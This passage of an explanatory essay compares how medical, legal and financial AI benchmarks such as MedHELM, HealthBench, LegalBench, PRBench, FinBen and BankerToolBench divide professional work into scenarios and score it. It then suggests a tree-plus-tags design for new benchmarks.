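The hospital from the earlier example, which wanted to test five kinds of request, would run into this problem repeatedly. Four of its five cells closely match tasks among MedHELM's 121. The fifth is the referral letter, and the nearest task to it is processing referrals. The table compares the hospital's needs with what models have to do in the benchmarks from the matching subcategories.

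| The hospital's cell | Closest MedHELM task | What the subcategory's benchmarks ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Factual medical question | Answer medical knowledge questions | Answers to exam questions and to questions about patients' records |
| Discharge summary | Generate discharge summaries | Discharge instructions, an account of the hospital stay, or a note on a consultation |
| Reply to a patient's message | Generate response drafts | A one-sentence summary of a conversation, or a judgement about confidentiality or who sent a message |
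| Referral letter | Process referrals | A yes-or-no decision on whether a patient qualifies for a clinic |
| Letter to an insurer | Correspond with insurers | Billing codes for a discharge summary |

MedHELM gives the hospital useful evidence about the first two cells and very little about the last two. It has four benchmarks on messages between patients and clinicians, but the model doesn't write a reply in any of them. The closest substitutes are two benchmarks in other subcategories, where the model answers health questions from the public.

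The hospital could still use the list of tasks, which is far longer than its own and probably includes work it had forgotten, but it would have to write most of the items itself.

### What the clinician survey checked

The sorting exercise tested whether the categories are distinct. 29 clinicians each assigned 21 subcategories to categories, and about 20 of the 609 answers differed from the MedHELM team's. The team takes this as a sign that the taxonomy reflects how healthcare professionals think about their work. That is plausible, but some answers are easy to guess from the names alone, such as placing "Conducting literature research" under "Medical research assistance".

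The exercise also covered only the subcategories, and the tasks below them are harder to tell apart. "Process appointment requests" is under patient communication, while "Schedule appointments" is under administration. Predicting whether a patient will need a specialist is decision support, but processing the referral is administration. A benchmark builder assigning items to tasks would have to settle many such cases, and the survey provides no evidence on whether clinicians would agree on them.

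Even perfect sorting couldn't show that the list is complete. If the team had left out surgery, the clinicians could still have sorted the remaining subcategories correctly.

The completeness rating addresses this question, but it is an overall impression that doesn't show which tasks were missing or how often they come up. The comments were more useful because they helped the team add a subcategory and a net 23 tasks, nearly a quarter of the original 98. A second round of comments might add more, but the final paper describes only one survey, which used the original draft. The 96.7% and the 4.21 therefore apply to that draft, although the paper calls the revised taxonomy "clinician-validated".

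The 121 tasks still leave out at least one of the review's 19 types, writing prescriptions. The closest task is handling patients' requests for refills.

According to the team's preprint, 26 of the 29 clinicians worked at Stanford, and nine were in internal medicine. The final paper describes all of them as physicians. They could judge whether the list covered a doctor's day, but they were less well placed to notice missing work in billing, scheduling or nursing. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, reports that administrators helped to gather use cases, but none rated the list's completeness. The final paper also credits some of its own authors with clinical review of the taxonomy, so the check may not have been fully independent.

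With little extra effort, the team could have run a better survey by sending the revised list to new people at other hospitals, including nurses and billing staff, and asking them to name tasks from their past week that were missing from the list.

### Full coverage of what?

MedHELM claims full coverage of its taxonomy. This is true of the 22 subcategories, the level at which it assigns benchmarks, because each has at least one benchmark.

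If each of the 37 benchmarks tested one task and no two tested the same one, they would cover 31% of the 121 tasks. Some benchmarks test several tasks, which raises coverage. MedAlign, for example, contains varied instructions from clinicians about patients' records. Others duplicate each other, which lowers coverage, including four that consist of multiple-choice questions on medical knowledge. The real figure is probably close to a third. Builders can raise coverage by counting it at a higher level of the taxonomy, so they should state the level when they report it.

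Fifteen of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark, and the team acknowledges that this limits what anyone can conclude about them. In some cases, that benchmark covers little of its subcategory. "Scheduling resources and staff" includes staff rotas, equipment and inventory, but in its benchmark the model has to determine whether a patient is eligible for hospice care. The sample item uses the same note about the woman with pancreatic cancer as ClinicReferral's. "Recording research processes" includes grant writing and planning statistical analyses, but in its benchmark the model has to determine whether a patient received another transplant. A model could do well on both benchmarks without being able to draw up a rota or write a grant application.

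By contrast, "Providing clinical knowledge support" has seven benchmarks for four tasks. They include the two benchmarks the team added after the preprint, MedQA and MedMCQA. Both consist of medical exam questions, although the team started the project partly because exams dominated medical benchmarking. Including them lets readers compare MedHELM with older results, but it adds evidence to the part of the taxonomy that already had the most.

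### Why administration came last

Dividing scenarios into categories reveals differences that an overall average would hide. MedHELM tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025, all since superseded, and converted their scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Category | Lowest to highest model score | Average of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 | 0.82 |
| Clinical note generation | 0.74–0.85 | 0.80 |
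| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 | 0.69 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 | 0.69 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 | 0.60 |

Every model did worst in administration. The team suggests that administrative work may involve data the models hadn't seen in training, and warns hospitals against using models for this work without testing them on the specific task.

The warning is sensible, but the ranking depends heavily on one benchmark. The administration score averages five benchmarks, and the models scored only 0.19 to 0.35 on the one for assigning billing codes. Without it, the average would be about 0.68, almost level with decision support and research. With only five benchmarks, the choice of one can decide whether a category looks weak. This doesn't show that administration is easy, because leaving out the hardest benchmark in the other two categories would raise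 their averages as well.

The team also scored the categories differently. In all six note-writing benchmarks, a jury of three language models rated each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity and usually completeness. The clarity scores were lenient, averaging between 4.7 and 5.0. None of the administration benchmarks used the jury; four required an exact match with a reference answer, and billing codes had to match the codes on record. Part of the gap between note-writing and administration may therefore come from stricter scoring of administration. To separate the effect of scoring from the effect of the task, the team would need some administrative tasks that end in a written document, such as a letter to an insurer.

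Outsiders can't easily check the administration items because four of the five datasets are private. The team keeps them private to protect patients and to keep the answers out of models' training data. Both are good reasons, but they mean outsiders have to rely more on the published task list and sample items.

### HealthBench: dividing conversations by what they demand

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, tests how models respond to 5,000 health conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI developed the benchmark with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and that it covers 26 specialties and 49 languages. For each conversation, doctors wrote a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring the answer.

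HealthBench divides its conversations into seven themes. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, one theme tests whether a model adapts its advice to countries with different resources and diseases, and another tests whether it adjusts its language for a layperson or a professional. A third, "health data tasks", covers work such as summarising notes and drafting documents. Other themes concern emergencies, uncertainty and whether the model asks for missing context. HealthBench also groups its rubric criteria along five axes, such as accuracy and completeness, so a reader can see in which themes a model failed and in what way.

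Many of HealthBench's themes describe behaviour rather than work, which catches failures that occur across different tasks. For example, a patient may mention chest pain while asking for a repeat prescription, booking an appointment or querying a bill. MedHELM would put these conversations in different categories, while HealthBench can group them as emergencies and report one score. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower and they were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for context.

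A hospital can't easily translate OpenAI's seven themes into jobs. It can't decide from a good score on handling uncertainty whether to let a model draft discharge summaries. The themes also mix behaviours with settings and types of work, so one conversation could reasonably fit several. A rural clinic's request to interpret an incomplete set of lab results could fit under global health, health data, uncertainty or missing context. The involvement of 262 doctors is a reason to trust the conversations and rubrics, but it doesn't show that the themes are the right ones. To judge the themes, a builder would want to see how OpenAI chose them and which candidates it rejected, much as MedHELM's survey shows for its categories.

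The MedHELM team criticises HealthBench for testing a model that acts alone, without follow-up questions or human oversight, and for leaving out structured work such as writing notes. The second criticism seems too strong, because one of HealthBench's themes is health data tasks. The team also calls HealthBench's conversations "single-turn", while *MDIA* (2026), a paper on an AI system for diagnosis, calls them "multi-turn". The two terms may refer to different things, since a benchmark can give the model a conversation with several turns and then score only its next reply. The model must take account of what the user said earlier, but it never has to deal with the user's answer to a question it asks.

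### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for medical staff. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* lists the benchmark's three areas as consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. These are kinds of work, so the division is closer to MedHELM's than to HealthBench's seven themes.

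OpenAI started with 15,079 conversations between clinicians and chatbots. *MDIA* describes how OpenAI reduced them to 525 by stratified sampling, drawing a set number from each of several groups. The conversations came from 50 countries. Starting from conversations makes the items more likely to be tasks that someone would give a chatbot. But it can miss work that clinicians haven't tried to give a chatbot, or that a chatbot can't do without access to the hospital's records. The three areas don't include administration.

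OpenAI also has an interest in the results. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the product scored 59.0, compared with 43.7 for answers written by physicians, and notes that OpenAI built the test. A company can benefit from such a test without manipulating scores, by choosing areas of work that suit its product.

### A Chinese taxonomy with several labels per case

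MedHELM is a tree in which each benchmark belongs to one subcategory. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each case by task, medical specialty, difficulty, and whether the answer is for a professional or a layperson. This Chinese benchmark has 2,500 cases and was built at the technology company Alibaba with 141 physicians.

A case can have several task and specialty labels. If a doctor asks for a treatment plan based on a patient's chart and lab results, the case could count towards treatment planning, chart understanding and test interpretation. Real clinical requests often combine tasks, and using several labels avoids forcing them into one category. But each case then affects several task scores, so a model that does badly on one group of patients may appear weak at all three tasks.

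The audience label is especially useful because it separates 1,496 cases written for professionals from 1,004 for patients, relatives and other laypeople, who may need different answers to the same question. MedHELM records who does the work in each category but doesn't report separate scores by who is asking.

Each added kind of label also multiplies the number of combinations, which leaves fewer cases for each. ClinConsensus has 12 tasks, 36 specialties and two audiences, which makes 864 combinations with about three cases each. Adding its three levels of difficulty makes more combinations than there are cases. Zheng and colleagues therefore report scores for one kind of label at a time and merge the specialties into eight groups. These scores show how a model does on medication instructions or on cases for laypeople, but they can't reliably show how it does on medication instructions for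 laypeople in one specialty.

The 12 tasks combine clinical work, such as treatment planning and follow-up, with language-processing exercises, such as finding the names of drugs or diseases in a text. None is administrative, which limits the benchmark's usefulness to a hospital manager, although administrative tasks would be hard to reuse from another country anyway. MedHELM's tasks include corresponding with insurers and calculating what patients owe, which would take up much less time in a tax-funded system. Diagnosis varies less between countries, but Zheng and colleagues still had physicians write the criteria with local practice and guidelines in mind.

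### Which roles the available benchmarks serve

*InclusionMed* (2026) uses a much simpler division to compare existing benchmarks, crossing three roles with three capabilities. The roles are patients and the public, healthcare professionals, and administration professionals. The capabilities are knowledge, reasoning and agency. Agency here means carrying out actions or producing a finished piece of work.

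The project screened 388 candidate benchmarks, kept four, and added one of its own. HealthBench Professional and DxFiles, the project's own set of 312 diagnostic cases, test reasoning by professionals. PhysicianBench and the health section of ALE-CLI test agency. In PhysicianBench, models work in a simulated record system, while the ALE-CLI section contains computing tasks from medical research. CHI-Bench tests administrative work in the United States, such as getting an insurer's approval before a treatment.

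| Role | Knowledge | Reasoning | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and the public | None | None | None |
| Healthcare professionals | None | HealthBench Professional, DxFiles | PhysicianBench, ALE-CLI |
| Administration professionals | None | None | CHI-Bench |

Six of the nine cells are empty, including the whole row for patients, but an empty cell may still have benchmarks that were excluded. The project dropped three knowledge benchmarks because models already scored too close to the maximum. It also dropped the original HealthBench, which includes conversations with patients, because its scores no longer separated the models well enough. Like OccuBench's filter for difficulty, these exclusions narrow the range of work tested.

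The 22 models in *InclusionMed* consistently scored lower on administration than on clinical roles, as the models in MedHELM did in 2025. Again, the scoring may explain part of the gap. The administration score comes from a single benchmark, CHI-Bench, in which a model passes a case only if it meets every requirement, while two of the four clinical benchmarks give partial credit. CHI-Bench also has only 75 cases.

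The hospital could build its own benchmark from a short tree of tasks and add a few labels to each item. It would use the tasks to decide how many items to write and who should write them. One label would record who is asking, and another would mark items in which the model has to notice an emergency or ask for missing information. The hospital could then report one score for discharge summaries and another for emergencies across all five kinds of request, without a separate category for every combination of task and labels.

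## Dividing law and finance into scenarios

The same piece of legal work can count as interpretation in one benchmark, corporate deal work in another and contract editing in a third. Benchmark builders have divided law by kind of reasoning, level of thinking, field of law and the document a client receives. They have divided finance by language-processing technique, bankers' workflow and level of thinking. Scores based on different divisions measure different things.

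Two assignments help show the differences. One is reviewing a change-of-control clause, a contract term that takes effect if one party gets a new owner. It might let a customer cancel the contract, or require the customer's consent to the sale. Before a sale, the buyer's lawyers search the company's contracts for these clauses, because one could let a major customer leave as soon as the deal closes.

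The other is checking a debt covenant, a promise that a borrower makes in a loan agreement. Borrowers often promise to keep their debt below a certain multiple of yearly earnings. Suppose the limit is 4, and a company has $380 million of debt and $100 million of earnings. Its ratio is 3.8, so it complies, and its earnings could fall by 5% before it reached the limit. But each loan agreement has its own definition of earnings. If this one requires the company to subtract $8 million of restructuring costs, earnings fall to $92 million, the ratio rises to 4.1 and the company is in breach. The arithmetic is easy, but finding the definition and reading it correctly is harder.

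### By kind of reasoning: LegalBench

In *LegalBench*, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier benchmarks treated all work with legal text as one skill, "legal reasoning", while lawyers distinguish several. They published a call for tasks in August 2022. Legal scholars and practitioners contributed tasks they considered useful in practice or interesting as reasoning, and the team combined these with existing datasets, for a total of 162 tasks from 36 sources. Each task is a set of at least 50 items with the same instruction.

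The tasks fall into six types, four of which come from a method that American law students use to structure exam answers. Suppose someone sues a company in federal court, and the court needs to know where the company is based. The company sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida.

- **Issue-spotting** is recognising that the case turns on the company's "principal place of business".
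- **Rule-recall** is remembering that the Supreme Court defined this as the place where senior officers direct the company.
- **Rule-application** is explaining that the chief executive and the board work in California.
- **Rule-conclusion** is answering "California".

The fifth type, interpretation, means working out what a text provides, such as whether a clause lets one company inspect another's accounts. The sixth, rhetorical understanding, means recognising the role a passage plays in an argument, such as whether a sentence in a judgment defines a term.

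| Type | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 |
| Rule-recall | 5 |
| Rule-application and rule-conclusion (same tasks) | 12 |
| Interpretation | 118 |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 |

Interpretation makes up 73% of LegalBench's tasks, partly because LegalBench splits two datasets into many tasks. It divides a dataset of contract clauses into 38 yes-or-no tasks, one for each type of clause, and a dataset of merger agreements into 34, one for each question. If each of these datasets had counted as one task, LegalBench would have 92 tasks, and interpretation would make up 52% of them.

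The six types gave lawyers and model developers a shared vocabulary, and developers can use them to identify which kind of reasoning a model needs to improve. They are less useful to a law firm, because each LegalBench task tests one step in isolation. A lawyer has to spot the issue, find the rule and apply it to the same facts, and a mistake at any step can ruin the advice. The first version of LegalBench also had no long documents, since most models at the time could process only a few pages at once.

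### By level of thinking: LawBench and LexEval

Two Chinese benchmarks divide legal work by how demanding the thinking is. Both draw on Bloom's taxonomy, which the psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his collaborators proposed in 1956 to help teachers set learning goals. It has six levels, from remembering to creating.

*LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) keeps the first three. Two of its 20 tasks test memorising, such as reciting a statute; ten test understanding, such as identifying what the parties to a case disagree about; and eight test applying the law, such as predicting a prison term. *LexEval* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2024) sorts its 23 tasks and 14,150 questions into six levels: memorisation, understanding, logic inference, discrimination, generation and ethics.

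The two teams often placed similar tasks at different levels.

| Task | Level in LawBench | Level in LexEval |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying arguments in a case | Understanding | Logic inference |
| Proofreading a legal document | Understanding | Discrimination |
| Summarising a legal text | Understanding | Generation |
| Predicting which statute applies | Applying | Logic inference |

Neither team made an obvious mistake. Both acknowledge that a task can involve several levels, and both classified each task by the main ability it requires. But proofreading requires a person to understand a sentence, judge it and rewrite it, and the task doesn't determine which of these is the main ability. The benchmarks also test proofreading in different formats. In LawBench, the model has to write out the corrected sentence, while LexEval uses multiple-choice questions for everything outside the generation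 level, so its proofreading items involve no rewriting. Scores for "understanding" in the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared.

Li and colleagues designed their levels mainly to help developers see which abilities to improve, and the levels may do that. A legal department would find it hard to act on them, because a level such as "discrimination" doesn't correspond to anyone's job there. Neither benchmark has a task on reviewing contracts.

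### By practice area and document: Harvey's benchmark

Law firms organise their work by field of law and by the document they have to deliver. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, uses the same division in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) explains that the team started with real client matters and broke them into the pieces a partner would delegate to a junior lawyer. This produced 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. In each task, the model receives a folder of files and an instruction of about fifty words, and has to produce a document for a partner to review.

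One of the tasks is a change-of-control review for the $458 million sale of a fictional software company. The model receives background on the deal and a folder of eight important contracts mixed with papers that may not matter. It has to find the change-of-control clauses, assess the risk each one poses to the deal, recommend what to do and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria, covering nine legal issues that the task's writers planted in the files. One criterion checks whether the memo reports that a particular licence stops being exclusive after the sale. Others check whether it totals the financial exposure and reconciles contracts that define a change of control differently.

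The model passes only if it meets all 57 criteria. Harvey argues that a report covering eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price of the deal. This all-or-nothing standard makes sense for a finished memo, but less so for a first draft that a lawyer will check.

The main weakness of dividing by practice area is that it scatters similar documents. Harbor, a platform that hosts the benchmark, displays the names of 100 tasks. Tasks involving loans appear under bankruptcy, real estate and venture capital, depending on the kind of borrower or deal. A bank that wanted to know how well a model reads loan agreements would have to search all 24 areas. If each task also had a document-type label, the bank could find the relevant tasks immediately.

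Other builders start with the document. *ContractBench*, released in October 2026, has 350 contract-review tasks across five types of agreement, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). Its scoring compares the model's edits with those of five attorneys. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) instead uses five broader functions: legal search, litigation, compliance, advice and transactions, and administration. These are easier to remember than 24 practice areas, but the advice and transactions category alone would cover most of what a corporate law firm does.

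### Several fields at once: Legal Research Bench

Some legal questions belong to more than one field. A dispute over a hospital's billing might involve health law, criminal law and administrative law. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses eight labels for areas of law, and 37.8% of its 413 questions have more than one. Practising US attorneys wrote the questions. Each question also has labels for the kind of research it needs, such as interpreting a statute or reconciling conflicting authorities.

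An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and its citations check out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best of 13 models released between February and June 2026, answering 42.9% of the questions correctly. The labels allow the same results to be broken down by area of law and by type of research. The average across models ranged from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law. Models averaged 20.4% on questions with conflicting authorities and 29.9% on the rest, and every model did worse on the questions with conflicts.

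A family lawyer learns from one result to be especially careful, and a developer learns from the other that models have trouble reconciling sources. With only one of the two divisions, one of these readers would have missed the result useful to them.

Because the labels overlap, though, the overall score isn't the average of the eight area scores. The 413 questions have 581 area labels between them, so averaging the area scores would count a question with two labels twice. It would also give the 22 immigration questions as much influence as the 128 administrative ones.

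### PRBench: how its topics and tasks came about

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) built *PRBench* at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. The benchmark has 1,100 conversations, 600 in finance and 500 in law, and 19,356 rubric criteria, all of them public.

The team based its first list of topics on usage data from Scale Showdown, the company's service for comparing chatbots. It then revised the list with experts to balance realism and difficulty, which left 13 finance topics and 12 legal ones. The list therefore reflects what people ask chatbots, but the difficulty requirement moved it away from the ordinary mix of requests. If a topic has a large share of the questions, that isn't evidence that lawyers spend a large share of their time on it.

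The tasks came from 182 professionals. Those in law had a law degree, and those in finance had a master's degree, a professional qualification for financial analysts or at least six years' experience. Each wrote only about topics they knew. The team asked the experts for questions that they or their colleagues would care about, or that clients had asked, and discouraged exam-style questions. The experts wrote 47% of the legal conversations and 26% of the finance ones from a layperson's point of view. The overall legal score therefore combines advice to lawyers and advice to the public in almost equal parts.

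About 30% of the conversations have more than one turn, and none has more than ten. In these multi-turn conversations, the expert talked with one of three openly available models to add context or clarify the question. The tested model writes only the final reply. All tested models receive the same conversation, which makes the comparison fair.

For each conversation, the expert wrote 10 to 30 criteria with weights from −10 to 10. A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, including negative weights for errors, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. A second expert reviewed each task, and independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. In November 2025, the best models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the hardest half of the tasks, selected by the tested models' average score, the best scores were 0.39 and 0.37. Newer models have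 since replaced the ones tested.

Experts also labelled each conversation by the kind of decision involved and by its likely economic effect. The legal decisions include which law applies, what a party must do, and how to negotiate. The same labels are used across the 25 topics, so a researcher can test whether models are worse at negotiation than at compliance in every field.

The team also sorted the criteria automatically into clusters of similar skills, and the models' scores differed widely in some of them. In one cluster on international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. An overall score would not show this difference, which would matter to a tax adviser. But a search through enough small clusters will turn up some large differences by chance, so confirming this one would require new questions on international tax.

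### What 114 countries can mean

Akyürek and colleagues report that the conversations span 114 countries and dependencies, as well as 47 US states and territories. They encouraged experts to hint at the relevant jurisdiction where there was one, but didn't plan a set number of questions for each country. An automatic classifier then assigned each conversation to its jurisdictions, so 114 is the number of countries and dependencies that came up at least once.

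If each of the 1,100 conversations concerned exactly one of the 114 countries, the average across both sectors would be fewer than ten per country. The true spread is certainly uneven, and many countries probably have only one or two questions. Combining the 114 countries with 25 topics gives 2,850 combinations, so 1,100 conversations would leave at least 1,750 combinations empty. Some conversations, such as those on cross-border takeovers, involve several countries, but they don't test any one country's law in depth.

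A bank in Kenya therefore learns very little from PRBench about how well a model knows Kenyan law. The users' questions are also all in English, although people in most of these countries often ask about the law in other languages. At least three of the 50 US states have no question.

The variety is still useful because models often assume that a user is American, and questions from many places can reveal this. The builder could pool the conversations from outside the United States and report one score for them. For individual countries, the number of questions for each one, or the number of countries with at least 20 questions, would be more informative than the total of 114.

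### Where the change-of-control review fits

| Scheme | Category for the clause review | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Interpretation | The model can tell what a single clause provides |
| LawBench | No matching task; closest to understanding | The model can pick out key points in Chinese legal texts |
| LexEval | Understanding if it only identifies the clause, generation if it writes a memo | The model has the general ability, but perhaps not with contracts |
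| Legal Research Bench | Business and commercial law, if rewritten as a question about the law | The model can find and cite the law on such clauses |
| PRBench | "Duty and obligation" if the client asks whether it needs consent, "negotiation and deal strategy" if it asks how to get it | The model can give sound advice in a conversation |
| LAB | Corporate mergers and acquisitions | The model can find all the clauses in a deal's files and report them |
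| ContractBench | The type of agreement that contains the clause | The model edits contracts much as lawyers would |

A model could do very well on LegalBench and fail on LAB, because reading one clause correctly is only part of the review. A lawyer who reads seven contracts perfectly but overlooks the eighth has still put the deal at risk. A law firm choosing a tool for deal work should give most weight to LAB, but a developer who wants to know why a model failed on LAB might learn more from the narrower benchmarks.

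### Finance by language-processing task: FinBen

Sources give different sizes for FinBen because it grew between versions. *FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024) first described 36 datasets in seven groups, all in English. The final version (Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a conference later that year, added six Spanish datasets, for a total of 42 in eight groups. Both versions have 24 tasks because the Spanish datasets repeat kinds of task already included in English.

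The eight groups are information extraction, textual analysis, question answering, text generation, risk management, forecasting, decision-making and Spanish. The first four are techniques from language-processing research, the next three are things people in finance do, and the last is a language. Judging the mood of a Spanish text about a company therefore goes under "Spanish", while the same task in English goes under "textual analysis". A bank in Madrid can easily find the Spanish score, but must regroup the datasets to compare a model's performance in the two languages task by task. Recording the language as a separate label would have avoided this.

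The names of the groups can also be misleading. A credit officer might look for covenant checks under "risk management", but in FinBen this group covers credit scoring, fraud detection, predicting bankruptcy and analysing insurance claims. Finding the covenant's limit in the loan agreement would count as information extraction, and calculating the ratio from the accounts would count as question answering. No single score would show whether a model can do both and use the right definition of earnings.

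This division made sense when models could do little more than the separate pieces. In the original study, GPT-4 extracted information well, but the models as a group struggled with text generation and forecasting. The division is still useful for finding which step goes wrong.

### Finance by workflow: BankerToolBench

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) covers a single job, junior investment banker. These bankers help companies buy other companies, sell themselves or raise money, and much of their work consists of making spreadsheets and presentations. The benchmark has 100 tasks, which took human bankers an average of five hours each and up to 21 hours.

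Its taxonomy is the closest of those discussed here to the way licensing bodies design exams. The team asked 129 bankers what they would value in an AI system and interviewed eight senior ones. It then ran a job analysis with 193 bankers to find out which valuable tasks junior bankers routinely do. The team used the answers to set a target for each type of task, and another 172 bankers wrote and reviewed tasks to match. Each task closely follows work its author had done at a bank.

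The team labelled every task by the department that would do it and by the kind of work involved. The table shows the largest categories.

| Department | Tasks | Kind of work | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers and acquisitions | 62 | Financial modelling | 37 |
| Leveraged finance (lending to companies with high debt) | 19 | Valuation and pricing | 30 |
| Equity capital markets | 10 | Client and marketing materials | 27 |

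The kinds of work divide further into 26 subcategories. One of these, "covenant headroom" (how far a company is from breaking its covenants), has a single task. That may be the right share of a junior banker's work, but it is far too little for a lender that wants to use a model to monitor its loans, whatever the model's overall score.

Another problem for the lender is that it employs few investment bankers. A credit officer at a bank checks covenants to decide whether to act against a borrower, and the borrower's own treasurer checks them to avoid a breach. An investment banker might check them to see how much more a client can borrow. The calculation is the same, but the documents, the purpose and the consequences of a mistake differ. A builder who divides finance by job could make each of these three a separate scenario.

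Lau and colleagues argue that broader benchmarks sacrifice depth. They point out that only 17% of the banking tasks in APEX-Agents, which also covers corporate law and consulting, require the model to produce a file, and that tasks in Finance Agent take a person about 16 minutes. Their own benchmark competes with these two, but the comparisons do show that benchmarks labelled "finance" can test very different work. No banker in their study rated any model's work as ready to send. The bankers were judging finished files, so a model could still score high on short financial questions.

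### Tax, and the idea of dividing by regulated activity

*TaxPraBen* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese tax practice, uses three of Bloom's levels, as LawBench does: memorisation, understanding and application. It uses these rather than regulators' own categories, even though much of finance is regulated.

Three of its 14 datasets come closer to regulated activities. They cover preventing tax risks, analysing tax inspections and planning to reduce tax. In one planning item, a company postpones some repairs so that they no longer count as a major overhaul. It can then deduct the whole cost at once, which roughly halves its tax bill for the period. The model has to explain the idea and get the figures right.

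These three datasets contain 600 of the 7,300 items, or about 8%. They share the "application" level with multiple-choice exam questions, so a good score at that level doesn't necessarily mean that a model can plan a company's taxes. The team seems to have recognised this problem, because it also links each dataset at that level to a real situation, such as calculating tax before filing a return or answering questions put to a tax office. For an accountancy firm, these situations would make a better main division than the three levels.

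A builder could apply the same idea to the rest of finance by starting from the activities for which a firm needs a licence, such as lending, giving investment advice or selling insurance. The scores would then correspond to the rules the firm has to follow, and a compliance officer could see which licensed activities lacked tests. But the list would leave out a lot of ordinary work. For example, checking a loan covenant is part of lending when the bank does it, but may not be a regulated activity when the borrower does it.

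| Scheme | Category for the covenant check |
|---|---|
| FinBen | Split between information extraction and question answering |
| BankerToolBench | Covenant headroom, with one task |
| PRBench | "Capital and funding", if the question is how much the company can borrow without a breach |
| TaxPraBen | Outside its subject; the application level, if extended beyond tax |
| Licensed activities | Lending for the bank, possibly nothing for the borrower |
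| LAB | The practice area of the loan, such as real estate or bankruptcy |

LAB appears in the table because a covenant check is partly legal work. A lawyer would usually interpret a disputed definition of earnings, and an analyst would calculate the ratio. Benchmark designers who put law and finance in separate sectors have to assign covenant checks to one of them, or the task may end up in neither.

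### Local law, private files and public datasets

The correct answer to a legal question can differ between states, whereas medical facts are mostly the same everywhere. In one PRBench task, a lawyer in New Hampshire has a client who filmed a police officer and now faces a charge of illegal wiretapping. The rubric gives points for noting how New Hampshire's wiretapping law differs from that of neighbouring Massachusetts. A model that applied only Massachusetts law could write a fluent, well-argued answer that would harm the client.

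Differences between legal systems can change which tasks belong in the taxonomy. Fei and colleagues emphasise finding and applying the right statute because, they explain, Chinese judges have to base decisions on statutes, while American and British courts rely more on earlier cases. Li and colleagues believe their six levels would suit any legal system. The levels may, but a builder in another country would still have to replace most of the items.

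The law also changes over time, so a correct answer to an undated question can become wrong while the benchmark still marks it as right. Drozdov and colleagues add an answer date to questions where the law might change, and 66 of their questions depend on whether a rule is still in force. BankerToolBench sets each task on a past date and shows the model only what was available then.

Confidentiality affects which work benchmark builders can test. The contracts in a company sale are private, and so are most loan files. Harvey's team therefore wrote fictional files based on real matters. The writers know exactly which problems these files contain because they put them there, whereas nobody has a complete list for a real deal. But planted problems may be easier to find than real ones, and a model may learn to predict them. Bankers writing for BankerToolBench instead recreated past assignments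 with data on real companies, which keeps the odd formatting and gaps of real accounts but favours companies that publish a lot.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) notes that many benchmarks that rely on expert assessment of professional work come from industry and are not fully public. Harvey calls its benchmark, LAB, fully open-source, but LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reported that only part of the dataset was available when LAB was released.

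Benchmark builders without access to private files tend to use whatever is public, and this can shape a taxonomy more than any principle. Guha and colleagues attribute LegalBench's emphasis on contracts and interpretation partly to how common such documents are. LawBench has two tasks on predicting prison terms and none on contract review, probably because court data is easier to get than clients' contracts. One of FinBen's credit-scoring datasets dates from 1994. Li and colleagues criticise earlier Chinese benchmarks for relying on datasets made for other purposes, yet 11 of their own 23 tasks use existing datasets.

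Listing scenarios before looking for data, as HELM did, guards against this because a bank could then see that the "loan monitoring" category has no data.

### Choosing the main line and recording the rest

Like the hospital's benchmark, most benchmarks in law and finance need a short tree of tasks and a few tags on each item. Each item has exactly one place in the tree, so the categories add up to the whole benchmark, and it is simple to set the number of items and calculate an overall score. Choosing which division to use for the tree is difficult.

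The builder can start by writing down the claim that the score should support. A law firm might write, "This model can draft due diligence memos for our mergers team." It should then divide the scenarios mainly by practice area and document, since the claim is about both. For the claim "This model has trouble applying rules to facts", the main division should be by kind of reasoning. A builder who can't decide between two claims may need two benchmarks.

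Next, in a trial, two people who know the work separately sort the same 30 or so recent assignments. If they often disagree, or if many assignments fit several categories, the division is a poor choice for the tree, and the builder can redefine the categories or turn it into a tag. This trial would probably have revealed the problem with proofreading in LawBench and LexEval.

The builder then lists the tags and sets their possible values. In law and finance, the list should nearly always include whose law applies, the date, the type of document and who is asking. Writers should tag each item as they write it. A classifier can add labels later, as in PRBench, but by then it is too late to notice that a country has only one question and write more. The table shows what two finished records might look like.

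| Field | Clause review | Covenant check |
|---|---|---|
| **Place in the tree** | Mergers: due diligence memo | Lending: loan monitoring report |
| Governing law | New York | England |
| Answer date | 1 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
| Documents | Supply and licence contracts | Loan agreement, company accounts |
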